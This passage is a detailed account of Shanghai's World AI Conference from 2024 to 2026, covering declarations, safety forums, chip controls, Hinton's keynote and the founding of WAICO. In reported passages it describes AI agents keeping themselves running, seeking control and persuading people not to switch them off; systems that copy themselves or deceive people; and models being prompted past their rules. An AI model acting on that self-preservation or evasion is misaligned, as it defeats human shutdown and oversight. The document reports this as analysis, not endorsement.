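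Other changes suggest that the ministry's role was more than nominal. One of its directors sat on the panel at the June 2024 press briefing. The year before, all the speakers had come from the city, its districts and the exhibition company. One of the three main forums in 2024 was about global governance, whereas the two plenary sessions of 2023 had covered technology and industry. Governance was already part of the conference in 2023, though less prominent. The organisers that year called the event a "governance council" and promised papers on the ethics of large models and the law of driverless cars.

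Li had read Xi's letter aloud in 2018 as the city's party secretary, and he recalled it in his speech as premier. He also cited the 2023 Initiative and the new UN resolution. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024) summarises his three proposals:

- Countries should do research together, let data cross borders, trade freely in equipment and keep supply chains stable.
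- They should help developing countries get networks, computing power and data, and offer small firms and the public cheap AI services.
- They should coordinate their rules and technical standards, and set up an international mechanism open to every country.

Free trade in equipment would have meant, above all, ending the chip controls, though the summary does not name any country as the obstacle. The third proposal followed an earlier objection by China, in its 2023 Initiative, to small groups of countries shutting others out of AI. Li gave no details of the mechanism.

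About 1,000 people attended the ceremony. The ministry named three foreign guests: Luís Roberto Barroso, the head of Brazil's supreme court; Dilma Rousseff, the former Brazilian president, who runs the development bank of the BRICS countries; and Gerd Müller, UNIDO's director-general. None of them could speak for a national government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that China also held a ministerial roundtable with more than 30 countries during the conference, where they discussed "bottom lines" for AI safety. If the report is right, the roundtable is better evidence of diplomacy, but it is not clear which countries sent ministers or whether they agreed on anything.

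Müller and China's industry minister opened the AIM-Global Centre of Excellence in Shanghai, which UNIDO had announced a year earlier. The centre is supported by the industry ministry and the city, and is meant to pass good practice and technology to developing countries. Müller also offered UNIDO's help in carrying out the UN resolution. His predecessor, Li Yong, had spoken at the conference's opening in 2019, while a deputy had come in 2023.

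### The Shanghai Declaration

At the same ceremony, Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary, announced the Shanghai Declaration. The full English text, *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024), has roughly a thousand words under five headings.

"Promoting AI development" is the longest part. It promises joint research in fields such as health, farming and education, a fair distribution of AI infrastructure, and shared platforms for putting technology into use. It calls for data to flow freely "in accordance with the law", which leaves each government's data law in place, and opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training" without explaining the phrase. A single sentence on jobs promises to monitor and mitigate AI's effect on employment and to improve the work that people do with it. The 2019 guidelines went much further, covering retraining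 and the redistribution of income. The section also affirms each country's right to make its own AI laws and asks foreign suppliers to obey them.

The section "Maintaining AI safety" puts data security and privacy first. The drafters wanted systems that people can review, monitor and trace, with humans making the decisions. They encouraged countries to test AI by level of risk and to review research for ethical problems. Most of the rest concerns misuse by people: hacking, disinformation, terrorism, organised crime and the theft of personal information. Military use does not appear, although it was in both the city's 2018 safety initiative and Xi's 2023 initiative. Machines that copy or improve themselves, which the 2018 drafters had wanted to put under security oversight, do not appear either.

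"Developing the AI governance system" names the United Nations as the "main channel" and calls for a greater voice for developing countries. It also calls for a global governance mechanism but does not specify whether that means a treaty, an agency or a series of meetings. The 2023 Initiative had at least supported UN talks on an institution. The lack of a proposed organisation here is slightly surprising, since China proposed one of its own only a year later.

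The last two sections are short. "Strengthening public participation and improving literacy" promises public consultation, surveys and education about AI. "Improving quality of life and increasing social well-being" lists good uses for the technology, from protecting biodiversity to caring for the elderly.

None of the five parts has a deadline, a budget or a way to check what anyone has done. The drafters did not define the risk levels or say who would run the tests. Roberts (2024) judged in *China's ambitions for global AI governance* that the document lacked detail and had little significance when read in isolation. In *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, Cai (2024) saw it as a way to extend the 2023 Initiative and put it into practice. Much of the wording does come from the Initiative, but the drafters softened its attack on "unilateral coercive measures" to a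 request to "avoid technical barriers", perhaps to make the text acceptable to more countries.

Probably no government signed it. Thome writes of "signatories" who agreed to the five points, and sentences beginning "We agree" and "We resolve" give that impression. But the text doesn't identify "we" or list any names, and it ends by looking forward to "positive responses from governments", which would be odd if governments had just signed it. The Bletchley declaration, by contrast, lists the countries that supported it.

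Accounts of who issued the text also differ. The foreign ministry credits the conference, while China Daily's *Shanghai sees moves to make AI benefit all* (2024) and Roberts credit the city. The most likely explanation is that the Chinese hosts wrote the Declaration and published it in the conference's name, and that "signatories" is a mistake.

The Declaration had one follow-up, a workshop on AI capacity that China and the United Nations hosted in Shanghai in September 2024. Officials and experts from nearly 40 countries attended, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, spoke at the opening. China Daily presents the workshop as a result of the Declaration, but it fits the UN resolution at least as well.

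### The safety forums

The day after the opening, Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, held a forum with foreign and Chinese researchers. Its speakers discussed dangers that the Declaration leaves out. A panel of four, including Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, agreed that existing methods of controlling models' behaviour could not guarantee safety. Song had explained that attackers can defeat these methods with specially designed inputs. Yang Yaodong of Peking University worried about systems that copy and improve themselves. Yoshua Bengio called for risk thresholds, early warnings, and designs that are safe from the start.

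Several Chinese speakers proposed numerical targets for AI safety. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu, suggested that 10% of AI research and development should go to safety, and the law professor Ji Weidong supported a third. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory proposed a "45-degree law", under which safety should advance at about the same rate as capability, as in a graph that rises at 45 degrees. The law is hard to apply because there is no agreed unit for safety. Other speakers at the forum described existing safety tests as insufficient and ad hoc.

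Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law said that regulating AI by level of risk had limits and that China was following a strategy based on values. The previous day's Declaration had encouraged countries to base their testing on risk levels. Zhang also thought that China, as a "leading follower" in the technology, needed rules that helped it develop.

The most practical disagreement was in the session on diplomacy. Robert Trager of Oxford University wanted governments to agree on international safety standards, with a reporting system that gives countries a reason to adopt them. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thought such agreements might be too hard for national leaders to reach for now. He preferred "safety in parallel", in which Chinese and American experts compare methods and each country improves its own practice. Sheehan's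 approach requires less of two governments that distrust each other, but it does nothing to stop one of them from falling behind on safety.

These accounts come from the organiser, Concordia AI (2024), which chose the speakers, so the speakers' agreement is weak evidence of Chinese opinion in general. However, a senior city official opened the forum and promised support for safety research, citing both the Bletchley declaration and China's Initiative.

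A second group used the conference to start the West Bund Dialogue, a network for discussing AI safety and governance. Its founding text sets out four principles: public benefit, respect for science, responsibility in proportion to risk, and quick adjustment as the technology changes. Members were to meet regularly, share standards and case studies, teach the public about AI, and take part in international talks. All 29 founding organisations are Chinese, including universities, the Xuhui district government, Huawei, SenseTime and the research arms of Alibaba and Tencent.

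### The exhibition under American chip controls

The fair did not shrink when the diplomatic meeting was added. By the organisers' count, more than 500 companies brought over 1,500 exhibits. Reuters' *Chinese AI firms showcase resilience at AI event despite US sanctions* gives "more than 150" products, perhaps a typo for 1,500, the figure Quartz (2024) also gives. Deals came to more than 40 billion yuan ($5.5 billion), according to China Daily's *AI conference points to China's large role* (2024), up from nearly 15 billion yuan in 2022.

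SenseTime launched SenseNova 5.5, a language model that it compared with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kuaishou, a video company, showed Kling, which makes short films from written descriptions. The hall also had a zone for 25 humanoid robots. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Guide to WAIC 2024* (2024) listed Unitree's H1, which can run, and Qinglong, a full-size robot with an open-source design, among the planned exhibits.

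Most exhibitors were Chinese. Reuters mentions a small number of foreign firms, including Qualcomm and Tesla, which showed its second Optimus robot. The organisers also listed Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and the French company Schneider. American companies were therefore still taking part, though they were far less prominent than in 2019.

Chinese executives talked openly about the chip controls. Zhang Ping'an, who runs Huawei's cloud business, admitted that China was short of computing power but rejected the idea that it could not lead in AI without the best chips. He wanted more innovation in cloud computing to make up for the lack of them. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek said that many Chinese models could rival GPT-4, which OpenAI had released sixteen months earlier. Robin Li of Baidu told the industry to stop concentrating on new models and build applications, arguing that a model nobody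 uses is worthless.

*A trip to Shanghai's AI mega-conference showed me that China's developers are still behind Silicon Valley* (Shao, 2024) describes a disappointing visit. Shao admired Kling but found mostly imitations of ChatGPT. When asked for a cute baby, an image program from the chip company Moore Threads produced one with bright pink skin and misaligned eyes. Many chatbots called for instructions in English, which made Shao suspect that they ran on foreign models. They could equally have been Chinese models trained mostly on English text.

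Shao agreed with Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, that China was at least two years behind in generative AI, and attributed the gap to a shortage of chips and the Chinese internet's smaller supply of text. The chip shortage was real, but the argument about text is weaker because Chinese developers can also train models on material from abroad. The estimate of a two-year gap became hard to defend six months after the conference, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that Thome calls a breakthrough.

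## 2025: China proposes a world AI organisation, and founds it a year later

Premier Li Qiang returned to open the eighth edition on 26 July 2025 and proposed setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably with its headquarters in Shanghai. A year earlier, the Shanghai Declaration had called for a global governance mechanism without specifying what kind.

### Li's speech and the 13 points

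Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, carries an English version of the official summary. Li wanted existing AI products to reach more countries, especially poorer ones, and offered to share China's experience. He also wanted researchers and companies to cooperate across borders, and governments to agree on a common framework of rules as soon as possible.

He called AI a global public good. Economists use that term for things like street lighting, which everyone can enjoy at once without using them up. Models that anyone can download come fairly close to fitting this definition, but the chips that run them do not.

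The summary has only one sentence on the new organisation, with nothing about members, powers, money or a date.

The conference also released the Global AI Governance Action Plan, whose 13 points fall into four groups.

| Subject | Points | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Building and using AI | 1, 2, 3, 9 | Joint research, fewer technological barriers, AI in industry and farming, public services that set an example and regularly check their systems for safety |
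| Infrastructure, open source and data | 4, 5, 6, 7 | Clean energy, data centres and networks, shared open-source platforms, lawful data flows, standards for energy and water use |
| Standards and safety | 8, 10 | Technical standards through existing international bodies, risk testing, shared warnings about threats, emergency response, research into how models work |
| International cooperation | 11, 12, 13 | The United Nations as the main channel, a UN scientific panel and dialogue on AI, help for developing countries, forums for companies and researchers |

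Much of this repeats the Declaration. The plan is more detailed on open source, where it proposes safety standards and the free exchange of "non-sensitive" technical resources, though each government could decide what counts as sensitive. The plan does not mention employment, military use or machines that copy themselves. It also omits the organisation that Li had just proposed, perhaps so that other governments could support the plan without joining anything.

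The UN soon fulfilled one of the Shanghai plan's requests. The General Assembly settled the terms for the scientific panel and the dialogue on 26 August 2025 (Magliveras 2026), and the dialogue first met in July 2026. The plan deserves little credit for this, because UN members had already agreed in September 2024 to create both bodies.

### The American plan

The White House had published its own AI Action Plan on 23 July, three days before Li spoke. Both governments wanted rapid innovation, more data centres and power, open models, and research into how AI systems work. The American plan assigned tasks to named federal departments, while the Chinese plan was a non-binding appeal to "all parties".

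The two plans differed most in their approach to other countries. Washington wanted to sell its allies complete packages of American chips, models and software, enforce its chip export controls more strictly, and resist Chinese influence in international bodies. Beijing wanted fewer barriers and a central role for the United Nations. Geopolitechs contrasts American leadership in setting standards with China's preference for the UN, which fairly describes the two texts. But in practice, a country with no AI industry would probably be a customer under either plan, since Chinese companies also have chips, models and cloud services to sell.

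### Guests and absentees

China Daily expected more than 1,572 guests from 73 countries and regions, including 12 winners of the Turing Award, the Fields Medal or a Nobel Prize. Its preview lists Google and Amazon among the companies, and Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell among the experts. Russell took part in safety talks in Shanghai that week. It is unclear whether Bengio came in person.

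The preview mentions no American official, and its list of prominent companies includes Google but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Google's exhibition stand was a small commitment. The best-known American guests, Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, were former senior executives at Google and Microsoft and could not speak for either company. They had written a book about AI with Henry Kissinger, who addressed the conference in 2021.

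On 24 July Schmidt and Mundie met Shanghai's party secretary, Chen Jining, together with Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, a Turing and Nobel laureate who had helped to develop the neural networks behind modern AI. At the opening ceremony two days later, Schmidt said that China and the United States should cooperate to keep AI under human control and discuss systems that seek weapons, copy themselves or learn without permission. Oddly, he wanted to respond to such behaviour with dialogue rather than simply shutting the systems down. He was more persuasive when he pointed out that nobody has a method for making AI reliably follow rules.

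### Hinton's argument

Hinton, then 77, was visiting China for the first time. He began his keynote with a small language model he had built in 1985, which represented each word by a set of features and used those features to predict the next word. He regards today's large language models as its descendants and believes they understand language much as people do.

Hinton then explained why digital minds might overtake biological ones. A sentence carries only about 100 bits of information, so people teach each other slowly. Identical copies of a neural network can each learn something different and then combine what they learned by averaging their internal settings. Elon Musk had made a similar comparison in 2019 and proposed brain implants as the remedy, but Hinton called for cooperation between governments.

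Hinton argued that an AI agent given almost any task has a reason to keep running and gain more control, because both help it finish the task. People could not count on switching it off, since a much cleverer system could persuade whoever controlled the switch not to use it, as an adult persuades a three-year-old. He compared the situation to keeping a tiger cub. The safe choice would be to get rid of the tiger, but he said AI is too useful to give up, and if one country did so, others would not.

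Hinton expected little cooperation on cyberattacks, lethal weapons or misinformation, because countries' interests differ. He thought their interests were the same on preventing an AI takeover, so a country that found a solution would share it. He proposed an international community of AI safety agencies to study how to make intelligent systems benevolent. He considered this a separate problem from making them intelligent, so rivals could share their methods for making AI benevolent while keeping secret how they made it intelligent.

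The separation between safety methods and capabilities may not hold. In a public conversation that afternoon, Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, asked whether one method could work at every level of intelligence, noting that Newton's laws fail near the speed of light. Hinton agreed that the techniques would probably have to change as systems became smarter. If so, a government might not be able to share its best safety methods without revealing something about its most capable models, and cooperation would be harder than the keynote suggested.

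Hinton also told Zhou that current chatbots that handle images as well as text are already conscious. He supported this with a puzzle about thin rods thrown into the air and frozen in place. About 114 times as many will be within one degree of horizontal as within one degree of vertical, though most people guess that the numbers are equal. The example shows that people can misunderstand familiar words, as Hinton thinks they do with "subjective experience", but it does not show that chatbots have subjective experience.

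### The Shanghai Consensus

Hinton had arrived on 22 July for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists. Yao and others presented the resulting statement, the Shanghai Consensus, the evening before the conference opened. Hinton had been deeply involved, according to Geopolitechs, but missed the press conference.

The scientists were responding to experiments in which AI systems had deceived people. They wanted developers to test powerful models thoroughly before release, internally and through outside assessors who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They said developers should tell the government if a model reached a critical threshold, such as being able to help a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons. They also called for more investment in systems that are safe by design, and for international "red lines" that outsiders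 can verify, with a technical body to coordinate national safety agencies.

The scientists' statement was more specific than the official Action Plan, which recommends risk testing without specifying what result should stop a release. It did not require any government to act. The body the scientists had in mind would share information about risks and standardise tests, a much narrower role than that of the organisation China went on to found.

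### Computers, models and robots

Before the fair, China Daily reported that it would feature more than 3,000 products, including over 40 large language models and 60 robots. Huawei showed its CloudMatrix 384, a computing system that was its response to the chip shortage its executives had discussed in 2024. Developers train a large model by dividing the calculations among many chips, which constantly exchange results. If the connections are slow, expensive chips sit idle. Huawei joined 384 of its Ascend 910C chips with fast optical links so they could work almost as one machine. Nvidia's comparable system, the GB200 NVL72, has 72 much more powerful chips.

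By outside estimates, Huawei's machine could do about 1.7 times as many calculations per second as Nvidia's but used nearly four times the electricity, or more than twice the energy per calculation. This trade-off was reasonable for a country with plenty of power and limited access to the best chips, although Huawei had to manufacture over five times as many processors for each system.

On the closing day the Beijing company Zhipu released GLM-4.5, a language model that anyone could download and modify. It has 355 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, but uses only about 32 billion of them for any given piece of text. In this "mixture of experts" design, one part of the network sends each piece to only a few specialised sections. Producing each word therefore takes far less computation than the model's total size suggests, but the computer still has to hold the whole model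 in memory.

Unitree, another exhibitor, had announced its R1 humanoid robot the day before the conference, at 39,900 yuan (about $5,600). It was 1.2 metres tall, weighed about 25 kilograms and had 26 motorised joints. The basic version had no working fingers, which limited its practical use. Samm Sacks, a China technology specialist, explains in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that robotic hands are hard to build because they need very small motorised joints. The low price probably mattered most to laboratories and hobbyists.

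### The signing in July 2026

Xi Jinping repeated Li's proposal on 1 November 2025 at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in South Korea, as TASS's *China proposes establishing global AI cooperation organization* reports. In June 2026 the Chinese government said it was speeding up work on the organisation, and CGTN presented it as an answer to calls from the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America.

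Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed the founding agreement of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists deputy prime ministers from Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the signatories. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. By contrast, no government is known to have signed the 2024 Shanghai Declaration.

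Xi opened the conference the next day, having appeared at none of the eight previous editions. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he called WAICO an important milestone in the history of AI. The title's claim that WAICO is the first such organisation needs a small qualification, because the Global Partnership on AI, a mostly Western group of governments, dates from 2020, though it has no founding treaty.

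Xi also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, Thome reports. In DigiChina, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says the speech was Xi's first known warning about "loss of control" over AI specifically. She doubts that he meant exactly what Western safety researchers mean, because Chinese officials also use "control" for political control and for reliance on domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group puts more weight on how prominently Xi discussed risk and early warning, which Chinese leaders had usually left to the end of their speeches.

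American guests had become scarcer still. Thome notes that none of the well-known Western technologists and former officials from earlier years came in 2026.

### What the agreement provides

According to Magliveras's article-by-article summary of the agreement, WAICO is to deal only with civilian AI. Its functions include training, joint research, support for open-source software, and matching members that need technology with members that can supply it. It is also meant to help members align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to bring its work on governance closer to the UN's.

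The organisation has two organs, a Council that takes decisions and a Secretariat. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Council must seek consensus, but if that fails it can decide by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 38 members and one vote each, a quorum would be 26, and 18 of those could pass a decision. China would have no veto under these rules, though as host and main technology supplier it will have other ways to influence the outcome.

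Members pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for international mail, which divides countries into classes. The Council may also accept money from companies, individuals and other bodies, as long as the money does not distort WAICO's purposes. Any state can apply to join, and a member can leave with at least a year's notice.

Magliveras thinks WAICO might one day produce binding rules that UN bodies would find hard to ignore. However, he does not identify an article that lets the Council bind members on how they regulate AI, and the functions he lists are mostly about coordination. His more immediate worry is that WAICO could begin work with very few full members, because the agreement takes effect after only three countries ratify it.

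### Who joined, and what has happened since

AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) counts 10 African and 12 Asian founders, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela. South Africa, Kenya and most members of the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN signed, according to Magliveras. The RCC, a post-Soviet communications body, also names Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan as founders in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

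On 30 and 31 July, eight more countries signed: Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica (Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026)). By mid-August there were 38 signatories. ChinaTechNews's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026) reports that the United States was then drafting a letter telling 35 countries they could not belong to both camps.

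Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union is known to have signed. Magliveras expects the EU to stay out because it already has a binding AI law. India's absence is more awkward for Beijing because Brazil, Russia and South Africa, the other longstanding BRICS members, all signed. *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion piece in The Week, suggests that India may have stayed out because of security concerns and its other alignments, and warns that it may lose influence over the rules.

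China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first of the 38 to do so (EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*). No other country appears to have followed by early December, so the agreement is probably not yet in force. So far WAICO has signatures but no known programme of its own. The training places Xi promised would come from the Chinese government, which could provide them without a new organisation.

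### Rights, sovereignty and access

Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, makes the main case against WAICO in *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments from CEIAS, a Slovak-based institute. He argues that China prefers talks between governments to forums that include companies, engineers and independent groups, and that it defends each state's sovereignty over its own internet, which in practice can mean deferring to censorship. He doesn't expect WAICO to replace existing institutions, but he thinks it could make Chinese practices seem normal by training officials and setting standards, and that its members could then promote those practices elsewhere.

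The documents support part of this. The Chair's Statement from the 2026 conference, as quoted by BRICS Africa Channel, includes respect for national sovereignty among WAICO's principles. Magliveras describes no organ for independent groups, although the Council can create subsidiary bodies. The 2025 Action Plan invites civil society and individuals to participate, and it supports governance with many kinds of participants. But the only rights it names are intellectual property rights and the "digital and intelligent rights" of women and children, and it does not address free expression or state surveillance.

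Beijing argues that a few rich countries and companies control AI while everyone else has little access and no say. Guterres made a similar point in Shanghai, saying that every nation needs a seat at the table. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, notes that most countries have no leading AI laboratory, so their leaders may care more about being left out than about Washington's objections. She doubts that China would put other countries' diversity above its own politics, or that it would welcome Taiwan's effort to build a language model from local data.

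These arguments only partly address each other. A government can gain a seat on WAICO's Council while its critics at home gain nothing, and Caster's objection does not help a country that cannot afford computing power. The complaint about access is the stronger part of China's case, and WAICO's appeal will probably depend on whether it provides that access. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China finds the offer more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology organisations, but wants a broader range of countries to sign before she believes in it.

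To Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, WAICO seems to be mostly a framework for projects that China already runs with individual countries, rather than a rule-making body. She thinks Chinese norms may spread more through the models and infrastructure that members adopt than through WAICO's documents. Adopting these models carries a safety risk, since studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier than comparable Western ones to prompt into breaking their own rules. WAICO could help reduce this risk by encouraging stricter testing.

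The offer also depends on Chinese companies continuing to give away good models. Xi repeated his support for open source in 2026, but Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, points out in the same collection that a company can hardly charge much for a model that anyone can download. Competition has already reduced the developers' profits, and she doubts that they can keep competing on those terms.
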